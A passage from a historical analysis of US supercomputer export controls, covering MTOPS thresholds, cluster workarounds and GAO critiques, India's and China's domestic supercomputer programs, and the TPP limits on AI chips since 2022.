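The committee wanted the United States to lower the thresholds for China if the Chinese government refused effective checks. Clinton instead raised them little more than a month after the report came out. Computer companies had lobbied for the increase for months, and Cox was among the Republicans who had said the industry needed help.

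## Clusters, repeated increases and the end of MTOPS, 1999 to the present

In July 1999, President Clinton announced the first of five increases in thirty months. The Arms Control Association reported that his chief of staff, John Podesta, wanted the controls to recognize "the practical impossibility of controlling" microprocessors that companies sold by the hundreds of thousands every month. The administration promised to review the levels every six months.

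The table gives the levels for Tier 3, the group of countries that included China, Russia and India. An exporter needed a license for any computer above the license level. Where the notice level was lower, section 1211 of the 1997 law required an exporter to notify the government before selling a computer between the two levels.

| Announced | License level (MTOPS) | In force | Notice level (MTOPS) | In force |
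|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | January 1996 | 2,000 | Under the 1997 law |
| July 1, 1999 | 12,300 | July 1999 | 6,500 | January 23, 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | By August 2000 | 12,500 | August 14, 2000 |
| August 3, 2000 | 28,000 | October 13, 2000 | 28,000 | February 26, 2001 |
| January 10, 2001 | 85,000 | January 19, 2001 | 85,000 | March 20, 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Early 2002 | 190,000 | Early 2002 |

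Until October 2000, the license levels in the table applied only to civilian buyers, and military buyers had lower ones. In July 1999 the Defense Department insisted on keeping that distinction, but the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) later dropped it. The distinction had rested on the belief that a four-processor computer was easier to obtain or assemble than an eight-processor one, a belief agencies no longer held.

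Because of the 180-day wait, the notice level that Clinton announced in August 2000 did not take effect until February 2001, when the license level was already 85,000 MTOPS. According to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for exporters, the next notice level took effect on March 20, 2001, so the earlier one applied for only 22 days.

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 15 months on average. It less than doubled in the first three and a half years, then rose fifteenfold in the next two and a half, doubling about every eight months. The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold over the same six years.

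### Thresholds set by forecast

The fifteenfold increase in the threshold over two and a half years came partly from faster processors and partly from a change in which computers officials treated as ordinary. The 1999 level for civilian buyers roughly matched a computer with eight Pentium processors, and the 2002 level matched one with 32 of Intel's newer Itanium processors. That is about 1,500 MTOPS per processor in 1999 and 5,900 in 2002, so faster chips account for roughly a factor of four and larger machines for another factor of four.

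Officials also based the levels on computers that were not yet on sale. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the administration set the level at 28,000.

Looking ahead made some sense, because earlier thresholds had often gone out of date before they took effect. But Harold Johnson of GAO objected to it at a May 2000 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). He said the government was relaxing controls "based on anticipated, not actual, sales". He added that the parts for these computers were spreading partly because the United States generally did not control processors, most of which came from American companies. The committee's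 chairman, Fred Thompson, called this "a self-fulfilling prophecy". American companies' plans to mass-produce a computer became the reason it could not be controlled.

The 2002 increase shows that forecasts of availability can be wrong. In December 2001 the Bush administration told Congress that 32-processor Itanium computers would be widely available early in 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one by May. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful machines.

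The forecast had come from the industry. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, which represented computer makers, had requested a higher threshold in August 2001, and industry representatives told defense officials that the new machines would flood the market. The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign availability, but its officials told GAO they had not because the industry had made its case informally.

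The 2002 threshold was therefore above the performance of almost any single mass-market computer. If ordinary hardware had passed the old threshold of 85,000 MTOPS, it had done so in clusters.

### How a cluster gets around the limit

The threshold applied to each computer separately. A buyer who wanted more computing power than the threshold allowed could get it this way:

1. Order ordinary PCs or workstations, each below the threshold. None of them needs a license, and the buyer can spread the orders among several dealers.
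2. Put a network card in each machine and connect them all through a switch. Companies in many countries make both parts.
3. Install an operating system such as Linux, which is free on the Internet, and software that passes messages between the machines.
4. Divide the problem. For a weather forecast, each computer takes one patch of the map and calculates the next few minutes of weather there. It then sends the values along its edges to the computers handling the neighboring patches, and they all repeat the process.
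5. Add more machines if the answer comes too slowly.

Suppose the threshold is 28,000 MTOPS and a laboratory buys 35 computers of 2,000 MTOPS each. Each computer is rated at a fourteenth of the threshold, so no government official reviews any of the purchases, even though the ratings add up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold.

The laboratory won't get the full benefit of 70,000 MTOPS on every task. Suppose each computer needs one second to calculate its patch of the map and two seconds to exchange results. It then spends only a third of its time calculating, and the 35 computers do the work of about 12. Processors twice as fast would cut each round from 3 seconds to 2.5 and speed up the work by only 20 percent, because the exchange would still take two seconds. In codebreaking, which needs almost no exchange, the laboratory would get nearly the full benefit of all 35 computers.

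In 1995 Goodman and colleagues left clusters out of their lower bound of controllability because networks were then so slow. By February 2000, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought an effective cluster was much easier to build than it had been three years before. They estimated that clusters of commercial parts performed up to a third as well as the best parallel computers of a similar design. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Programmers could write for a cluster as they would for most other parallel computers, and universities around the world taught them how.

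A buyer who can accept a third of the performance, or can afford more machines, can therefore get around the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not prevent this unless the government was willing to require export licenses for ordinary office computers.

### What GAO found in December 2000

In December 2000, GAO published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. Its main evidence was that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the Tier 3 threshold was 28,000. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported the 70,000 figure in May 1999, and Livermore had since confirmed it. The Livermore analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

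GAO also printed a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. A second Indian facility was advertising a system made of workstations and commercially available network parts. The facility was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that might divert technology to weapons programs, so an American company would have needed a license to sell to it.

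These examples show that Indian scientists could build clusters, but GAO gave no speed for either one and did not claim that any Tier 3 country had reached 70,000 MTOPS. It is also unclear how much useful work that figure represents. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors in a cluster is inaccurate because it ignores the time the machines need to distribute tasks and exchange results.

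Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that the expertise to build clusters was available worldwide, including in China and India, but stressed that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Staff have to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the computers, their disks and the archives. A supercomputer vendor supplies software that automates this work, and without it staff have to do the work by hand. The Livermore analysts thought the manual work might be much less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap.

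Some tasks would not run well on a cluster, because certain problems do not divide into parts and some battlefield systems need answers too quickly. A threshold on single machines could still limit foreign buyers' ability to perform those tasks. In August 2000 the administration acknowledged that a small number of such tasks existed, but did not tell Congress which they were.

GAO also thought the administration had justified its increases poorly in other ways. The law required the president to cover every potential military use of computers up to the new level. GAO found only 22 uses in his August 2000 report, although the administration's own source had identified 172 on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 were on machines between the old threshold of 20,000 and the new one. But the source also cautioned that running a program on a fast machine does not prove that the program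 needs that speed, so some of the 47 may have been possible on computers below the old threshold.

### Looking for something else to control

GAO collected twelve ideas from government and industry experts for fixing the system but did not judge whether the ideas were feasible. Most would not have helped with clusters.

Some alternatives to MTOPS were new ways to rate a computer. Officials could count its processors, for example, but experts did not agree on what a processor was. They could time each computer on a standard test program, but designers might then tune their machines to that program. Or they could tie the threshold to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, but that would not stop anyone from connecting computers after delivery.

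Another option was to control the network parts that clusters need, but these were cheap and companies around the world made them. The government could also control the software, but the operating systems were free or sold in enormous numbers, and the owners of the most sensitive programs already kept them secret. It could attach monitoring devices to exported computers, but a device could not determine a program's purpose, and an unsupervised owner might tamper with it.

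Two of the ideas reappeared in the reform of 2006. Livermore's analysts had discussed raising the threshold to the level that clusters could reach, which would at least end licensing for computers that a buyer could match by clustering PCs. An official in the Defense Department's supercomputing program had wanted to concentrate controls on machines with specialized processors and very fast access to memory, such as those from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu. Industry experts put the total market for such machines at about 300 a year, few enough for a government to track, much as it had tracked mainframes.

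### Were any hardware controls still worth keeping?

The Stanford group had already returned to this question in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer 1998). They concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but it was becoming difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would be severely impaired without a computer the United States could still control.

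As in 1995, they lacked the information to test the second condition, because American national security agencies answered few of their questions. The administration nevertheless relied on their study when it told Congress in 2000 that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries had little experience with such applications. That may well have been true of most countries, but the administration acknowledged that Russia and China had the necessary expertise.

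At the Senate hearing in May 2000, Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project defended the controls, arguing that no group of countries could maintain controls if each member sold whatever another country would sell. He described a Chinese company that had tried to buy an advanced machine tool from the United States and then got one from Europe. He considered this a victory, because American officials could still ask European governments to refuse a sale to Iran, and no one could object that the Americans had sold the tool to China.

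Milhollin conceded that some goods had got past CoCom's controls, but he called CoCom a great success because Soviet buyers often received no training, manuals or spare parts, and their equipment soon became useless. This argument is weaker for clusters, because a laboratory can buy a replacement for a broken PC.

Dan Hoydysh, co-chair of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, said his industry wanted to sell business servers with two, four or eight processors, not to free supercomputers from control. By comparison, the French Atomic Energy Commission had ordered a computer to simulate nuclear weapons with 2,500 processors and about 5 million MTOPS, 250 times the civilian threshold at the time. He argued that American companies needed export profits to pay for the research that kept them ahead, and noted that four of the ten largest server vendors were foreign.

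The French computer is a good reason to doubt that an eight-processor server would transform an established nuclear program. It is weaker evidence about other military work, much of which needed only a fraction of that speed. Johnson repeated GAO's complaint that the government had not fully assessed the security risks, and added that a proper analysis might justify concern about levels above the existing threshold.

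Milhollin and Hoydysh agreed on at least one measure. Milhollin had listed 50 Chinese organizations that he considered dangerous buyers, and proposed requiring a license application for any order from them. Hoydysh had told him that the industry would welcome more guidance on whom to avoid. A list of buyers does not go out of date when processors get faster, although it does little to stop a customer who buys 50 PCs in a shop.

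Ten days before leaving office, Clinton raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS, and his administration announced that it "would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware exports". It left that decision to George W. Bush's incoming administration but saw merit in continuing to control sensitive software, according to Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The new threshold was above the 70,000 MTOPS that GAO had reported for clusters a month earlier and more than 30 times the rating of the fastest Pentium III, so ordinary desktops were no longer close to it.

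Colin Powell, Bush's nominee for secretary of state, broadly agreed. He told senators that high-performance computers were now "all over the world, and if we don't sell them, somebody else will."

The Bush administration was divided over clusters. The State Department defended the 2002 increase by telling GAO that clusters had made it impossible to control high-performance computers effectively. But the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster does not provide the same capabilities as a single powerful computer. GAO likewise thought the increase would let countries of concern buy computers they had trouble building themselves.

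These positions can be reconciled by distinguishing two kinds of work. If the best clusters had doubled in speed every 18 months since May 1999, they would have reached about 240,000 MTOPS by January 2002, comfortably above the new threshold. On that estimate, the State Department was probably right about work that divides easily among processors. But for work in which processors constantly exchange data, a 190,000-MTOPS machine could be a real improvement on anything a Chinese laboratory could assemble.

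The United States also made the increase without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree, and State Department officials warned that this might make later agreements harder. The members adopted 190,000 MTOPS that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching change to the American control list a year later. After that, exporters could ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license to any country not under embargo or sanctions.

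### A new formula in 2006

By then the government was licensing very few computers. In fiscal year 2005 the Commerce Department approved 13 applications, worth nearly $4.4 million in total, and refused none for Tier 3. American companies exported about $46.5 billion worth of computers that year.

Officials still wanted to control the most specialized machines, but MTOPS made these hard to single out. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform very quickly for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), this could overstate a computer's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also arguably underrated vector computers, whose processors apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once. These machines were especially good at some of the military calculations that officials cared about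 most.

The Defense and Energy Departments reviewed the alternatives in 2004, and the United States and Japan proposed a new measure to the other Wassenaar members. They agreed to it in December 2005. It took effect in the United States on April 24, 2006, as adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The formula is:

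APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which each processor performs 64-bit floating-point operations, in teraflops. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. If two computers each have a peak rate of 1 teraflop, the one with vector processors scores 0.9 WT and the one with non-vector processors scores 0.3 WT. The first threshold was 0.75 WT, so an exporter needed a license to sell China the vector computer but not the non-vector one.

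The weights differ because ordinary computers usually achieved a smaller share of their theoretical speed on real programs than vector computers did. Officials took a factor of three as a rough average over a range of applications. For an ordinary computer, 0.75 WT corresponds to a peak of 2.5 teraflops, and for a vector computer, to about 0.83 teraflops.

Officials chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese organizations already had clusters of commercial parts that appeared on the Top500. They treated these clusters as evidence of what China could get without help. This followed the lower-bound method of 1995, except that clusters now counted.

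The bureau expected license applications to fall by about 90 percent over the next six months. In absolute terms, this meant six fewer applications.

### GAO's objections to the new threshold

In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO, by then called the Government Accountability Office, reported that the agencies had collected a great deal of data but had not recorded how they used it to choose the new level of 0.75 WT. An outsider could not tell why they had preferred that figure to the others they considered. The agencies had also relied on the Top500, whose organizers depend on information from manufacturers and users and acknowledge that it may contain errors.

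The change also lifted license requirements for computers that officials had recently considered sensitive. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. At the new level, 28 of them would have needed neither a license nor conditions, even for export to China or Russia. The administration did not mention this to Congress, and it had not assessed what those countries' armed forces could do with such machines.

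The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they had compared the Top500 figures with the results of their own tests. The Defense Department said a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too quickly. It added that computers last three to six years, so many of the exported machines were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer no longer useful to the American government may still be useful to another country's military.

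The department was probably right that nobody could list every use, but it could have examined the most important ones, as Goodman and colleagues had recommended in 1995. Defense officials told GAO that an assessment of selected applications would be more useful to Congress than the one the law required, but they did not provide such an assessment.

### What ended and what remains

The 2006 rule removed MTOPS from the computer chapter of the control list but kept it in the electronics chapter for some microprocessors. It also abolished a separate category of high-performance computer controls, which duplicated other rules. The country tiers had already become simpler in 2001, when Tier 2 merged into Tier 1.

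Much of the legal structure survived:

- Exporters still needed a license to sell a computer above the threshold to a Tier 3 country, and the application had to include a security plan signed by the user.
- They still had to file reports after shipping such a computer.
- The president still had to justify an increase to Congress 60 days in advance.
- Sales for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work could still require a license below the threshold.
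- Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained under much stricter limits. For them the control started at 0.00001 WT, roughly the performance of Intel's 386 processor from 1985.

The APP threshold has also had to rise. Wassenaar members agreed on an increase in December 2009, but the United States did not implement it until June 2011, according to a summary by Visual Compliance (2011). A later American control list set the level at 3.0 WT, and Britain's version of the shared list has used 29 WT, about 39 times the original figure. Countries adopt Wassenaar changes at different times, so the current American level may not match the British one. *Classification Details*, an online guide to the American list, shows that the control-list entry for computers and the license exception named after APP both still exist.

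Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, shows how far hardware has advanced since 2006. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip developers commonly use to train AI models, and it peaks at about 67 teraflops for 64-bit floating-point work. The rule applies its 0.9 weight to this rate only for vector processors, whose vector registers must hold at least 64 numbers each. The H100 handles numbers in groups of 32, so the 0.3 weight seems to apply.

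The chip's APP is then 67 × 0.3, or about 20 WT. This is 27 times the 2006 threshold for an entire computer but below 29 WT. With the vector weight, its APP would be about 60 WT, which is above 29 WT. At the 0.3 weight, a server with eight H100s would come to about 160 WT if all eight counted together.

APP is also a poor guide to how useful the chip is for AI. Developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the H100 can perform almost a quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15 times its 64-bit rate. APP's designers left out arithmetic on short numbers because it exaggerated the scientific value of cheap processors, so the H100's 16-bit speed doesn't count toward its score.

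## How India and China built supercomputers under the controls

Engineers in India and China built supercomputers while American export controls applied to both countries, though many of the machines ran on imported chips. Opponents of the controls often said that refusing to sell a country a supercomputer encouraged it to build one, and that the United States would then lose the sale, gain a competitor and have no say over how the new machine was used. India and China are the usual examples, but some of their programs began before the refusals that supposedly caused them.

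### The Cray that the United States would sell

India had been short of large computers since the 1970s. In his memoir *Parallel Computers* (1996), Venkataraman, who founded a defense computing project, blames this partly on American reluctance to sell mainframes after India's 1974 nuclear test, and also on a lack of foreign currency, pressure to buy Indian machines, and decision-makers who knew little about computers. When India began building its own large computers, the country's mainframes peaked at less than 10 megaflops, according to Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*. The Cray-1 of 1976 was more than 16 times as fast.

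In the mid-1980s the Indian government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. American officials worried that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons, or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock over safeguards before a tentative agreement in December 1986. The United States had apparently stopped insisting that Americans operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India had shown interest in a Japanese model, but the United States and Japan had already agreed on rules for competing for the order.

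India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled in October 1987 for the single-processor X-MP/14, a sale worth $20 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, a minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable". His written answer, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), adds that the two models used identical processors. The refusal therefore left India with one fewer processor, but of the same generation. The government signed the contract on May 5, 1988, according to a later Rajya Sabha answer (1988), and the forecasting center NCMRWF dates the computer's inauguration to March 25, 1989.

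The computer stayed under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram 1996, *Fray over Cray*). The safeguards seem to have worked. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away engineers who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach (1993, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery*) cites that report in his account of a second Cray, which never reached India. Cray built this $10 million machine around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration spent two years debating the safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

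### PARAM and its imported processors

India decided in 1987 to develop its own supercomputer. In August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which had three years to build a machine with a peak speed of 1 gigaflop.

C-DAC delivered the first full PARAM on time, in 1991. It contained 256 transputers, processors that the British company INMOS had designed to be linked together. Each had a peak speed of about 4 megaflops, giving the machine a total peak of about 1 gigaflop. On real programs it reached between 100 and 200 megaflops.

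The transputers soon proved too slow, so C-DAC added Intel's i860, which had a theoretical peak of 60 megaflops. A PARAM with 16 of the new nodes did as much useful work as the old model with 256. The next model, the PARAM 9000, used SuperSparc II processors, another American design. So most of the increase in speed per node came from chips that C-DAC bought.

Patnaik writes that C-DAC's staff developed everything themselves and that "only the chips were imported". This slightly understates the importance of the imports, since the chips did the arithmetic. C-DAC still had to connect the processors and write more than a million lines of software. The work took over 300 person-years.

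The defense project, PACE, also depended on foreign chips. Its engineers began with Motorola processors and later designed a coprocessor three times as fast as Motorola's. A foreign factory had to make it, and by the time the samples arrived, partly because of delays there, newer chips had overtaken it. PACE's successor used 32 HyperSparc processors and approached a gigaflop. Venkataraman concluded that a country needs to be able to manufacture chips as well as design them.

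### Did the refusals start the Indian programs?

In Washington, both supporters and opponents of the controls thought they had led India to build its own supercomputer. A Cray official told Auerbach that the American government had "essentially created competition for Cray". Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project said the outcome vindicated the policy, because the machine India had to build was weaker than the best American models.

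The Bangalore dispute cannot have started PARAM, because C-DAC already existed when Cray built the disputed machine. The negotiations over the weather computer are a more plausible cause. Patnaik names two major motives, the delays in getting that computer and a belief that Indian scientists were good enough to do the work.

Venkataraman's account is stronger evidence, because he was there. In March 1987 the defense minister's scientific adviser told him that the designers of India's light combat aircraft needed a supercomputer but could not get a Cray, and that the only alternative was to build one. By December Venkataraman had moved to Hyderabad to build it. The United States offered India the X-MP/14 between those dates, but the offer would not have helped him because its safeguards barred aircraft designers from using the machine.

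Goodman and colleagues also think that the safeguards drove Indian scientists to build their own machines, but they date the weather computer's installation to 1986, almost three years too early. India approved its program in 1987, before the safeguards were in operation, so frustration at working under them cannot explain the decision, though frustration with the terms under negotiation might.

Some Indian work on parallel computers came earlier. The first Indian multiprocessor, the MH1, was built in 1986 with four Intel processors. In 1996 a former C-DAC scientist said that the National Aerospace Laboratories and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre had been developing computers for ten years. Those projects may have been responses to the deadlock or to the older shortage, but parallel computing was also a popular research subject everywhere. Caltech had shown in the early 1980s that 64 ordinary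 Intel processors could work together.

Without the dispute, India would probably still have had small research machines. It might not have founded a national center with a three-year deadline.

### When Cray came back

C-DAC sold 30 PARAMs between 1991 and 1996, four of them abroad. Two of the early buyers were research institutes in Russia. A PARAM cost about $350,000 in 1993, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray.

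In 1996 the United States relaxed its controls, and Cray, by then part of Silicon Graphics, returned to the Indian market. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, asked why India should let foreign companies into such a small and risky market. Several of his engineers had left for Silicon Graphics. Even the atomic research center was planning to buy a Cray, and the head of its computer division said this was because the center's own parallel machines would need modification for some high-speed jobs.

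Engineers had meanwhile tried the weather center's Cray program on PARAM. One of them told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the speed was unstable. Bhatkar replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Neither was neutral, and the engineer by then worked for Silicon Graphics.

The customers mostly chose imports. The weather center bought Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017 and IBM machines in 2010 and 2013. *Supercomputing in India*, a C-DAC presentation (Kuvelkar, 2019), lists Cray or IBM as the maker of each of India's five fastest computers and ranks C-DAC's best machine seventh.

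Three decades after PARAM, India still had the skills to design and connect a supercomputer, but it was still importing the processors. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* gives a measured speed of 8.5 petaflops, or 8.5 million gigaflops, for a 2023 C-DAC system that an Indian company supplied. Its processors came from Nvidia and AMD. C-DAC has also developed a network called Trinetra, which one of its newer machines uses, according to the Press Information Bureau.

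### China's Galaxy machines

China's main program began in 1978 at a military university in Changsha, where engineers set out to build a machine like the Cray-1. CoCom had controlled exports to China for more than two decades by then, so no particular refusal can have triggered the project. Yinhe-1 (Galaxy-1) passed its official tests in 1983 at 100 million instructions per second. Galaxy-2 followed in 1992, with four processors and 400 megaflops.

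That same year C-DAC introduced a PARAM with i860 processors and a peak of 1.5 gigaflops, nearly four times that of Galaxy-II. India had started ten years later than China, but it bought its processors. Comparing peak speeds overstates PARAM's advantage, because Galaxy-II was a vector machine and probably achieved more of its peak on real programs. Under the APP formula of 2006, Galaxy-II would score 360 weighted megaflops and PARAM 450.

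Goodman and colleagues found that China did not have a thriving supercomputer industry by the 1990s, which suggests that export refusals do not reliably stimulate domestic industry. The Chinese government concentrated its money on products that could compete abroad and imported technology that China could not make well. Supercomputers fitted neither policy, because Chinese companies could not build competitive ones and foreign governments restricted their sale. The government gave them piecemeal support, usually as basic research.

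By 1995, more than a dozen Chinese institutes were building parallel machines, many with transputers, i860s and other Western processors. Galaxy-III, which China unveiled in 1997, also used Western microprocessors. It reached about 10,000 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the fastest American computers exported to China at the time.

### Tianhe, Sunway and the refusal of 2015

China took first place in the Top500 ranking in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, another machine from the university in Changsha. Most of its speed came from Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, although Chinese engineers designed the network that connected them. Its successor, Tianhe-2, used Intel chips and led the ranking for three years. American suppliers were free to sell these processors, so the two machines are evidence that China was willing to invest in supercomputers even when the US had not blocked the sale of parts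 for them.

The speeds in the table come from the ranking's standard test, in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations.

| Machine | Ranking | Measured speed (petaflops) | World rank | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.6 | 1 | Intel and Nvidia |
| Sunway BlueLight | November 2011 | 0.8 | 14 | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.9 | 1 | Intel |
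| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93.0 | 1 | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2A | June 2018 | 61.4 | 4 | Intel, with Chinese accelerators |

In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and three national supercomputing centers on its list of restricted buyers because it believed the Tianhe machines were aiding work on nuclear weapons. It also refused Intel a license to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. These restrictions applied to particular customers, regardless of how fast the chips were.

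Sixteen months later, Sunway TaihuLight took first place with Chinese processors. The refusal cannot have started the Sunway project, though it may have brought it more money or attention. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it normally takes years, and the same line of Chinese processors had already powered Sunway BlueLight in 2011. The dates therefore don't support the common claim that TaihuLight proves the refusal backfired.

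TaihuLight's lead also depended on the benchmark. On a second one, which relies more on memory and communication, it reached about 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the older Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. Weak memory and communication had also kept PARAM's useful speed below its peak.

Tianhe-2A, the upgraded version of Tianhe-2, is better evidence that the controls stimulated domestic development. Its builders had planned to use new Intel chips, but after the refusal they used an accelerator designed at their own university instead. They announced the substitute within months, so they had probably been working on it already. Without the refusal, it might have remained a research project. They also kept the main Intel processors they already had.

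Other Chinese buyers kept using American chips. In Kuvelkar's summary of the November 2019 ranking, China had 227 of the world's 500 fastest computers, against 118 for the United States. Intel made the main processors in 470 of the 500, IBM in 14 and AMD in three, so at most 13 of the Chinese machines could have used main processors from other companies.

### Delay, added cost and stimulus

Delay is the easiest effect to see. The deadlock over India's weather computer had begun by late 1985, and the machine entered service in March 1989. Buying and installing a Cray would have taken some of that time anyway, but without the dispute India could probably have had the two-processor model a year or two earlier. The aircraft designers, who needed a supercomputer in 1987, waited longer. The 128-processor machine that PACE gave them in 1992 was already too slow for their work. Tianhe-2A entered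 the ranking about three years after the refusal, although its builders had hoped to finish the upgrade much sooner.

The added cost is harder to estimate. Patnaik puts the budget for C-DAC's first three years at 375 million rupees, and Kuvelkar puts it at 300 million. In Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994), U. N. Sinha, who led the aerospace laboratories' rival project, put the price of the Cray at 200 million. The first PARAM cost perhaps one and a half to two times as much as an imported machine. C-DAC also had to train more than 200 scientists to use it and help them rewrite their programs. Only part of this money was a cost of the refusal, because India also got a design that it could reproduce cheaply, and it might have paid for some of the research even if it had got a second Cray for Bangalore.

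The United States also lost some control over how India used supercomputers. American guards could keep missile engineers away from the weather center's Cray, but nobody could stop India from using a PARAM in its nuclear program or selling one to Iran.

The controls stimulated domestic supercomputer development most in India in 1987 and 1988, when the founders of its programs cited the Cray that India could not buy as one reason. The programs succeeded quickly because the controls covered complete computers but still let India buy processors. China's engineers had less success in the 1980s, when they tried to do without Western parts. The 2015 refusal applied to the processors themselves, so the buyers on the list, at least, could no longer build supercomputers the way India had. China could respond because it had been designing its own processors for years.

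## AI chip thresholds since October 2022

The 2015 refusal kept Intel's processors from four Chinese buyers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department went much further and required a license to sell anyone in China a chip above a certain performance level. It was mainly concerned with GPUs, most of them designed by Nvidia, that companies use to train AI models. Under the older rules a laboratory could get around the limit with a cluster of PCs, but a threshold on the chip applies no matter how many chips a buyer connects or what kind of computer they are in.

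### Calculating total processing performance

The measure for these chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula doubles it because multiplying and adding are two operations. Manufacturers already count both when they advertise a chip's speed, so in practice the formula's result is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits.

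Nvidia lists its A100 chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 gives the same score. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. *BIS Reverses Course*, an analysis by the vendor Introl, gives the same figure. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

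Nvidia's brochures often show speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. TPP ignores these.

Like the old CTP formula, TPP measures theoretical peak performance and has no term for memory. It also counts arithmetic on short numbers, which APP leaves out. If TPP counted only 64-bit arithmetic, the H100 would score 67 × 64, or about 4,300, and fall below the 2022 threshold.

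### A line just below the A100

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license only for chips that met two criteria. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP, a name introduced a year later. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The requirement applied only to China, and officials would normally refuse a license.

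Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, was the standard chip for training large models by 2022. It scored 4 percent above the first limit, and its link to other chips ran at exactly the second limit, 600 gigabytes per second. The close fit suggests that officials started from a chip whose export they wanted to block and set the limits to catch it. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had started instead from the most powerful computer whose spread could not be controlled.

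The same rule also covered clusters, requiring a license for any item under American jurisdiction if the exporter knew it was going into a Chinese supercomputer. JD Supra gives the definition of a supercomputer as at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. Unlike CTP, this limit applies to the combined performance of all the hardware in that space. At 67 teraflops each, roughly 1,500 H100s would reach it.

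### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that met both criteria, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the link and leaving processing performance unchanged. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023. It had the H100's full TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

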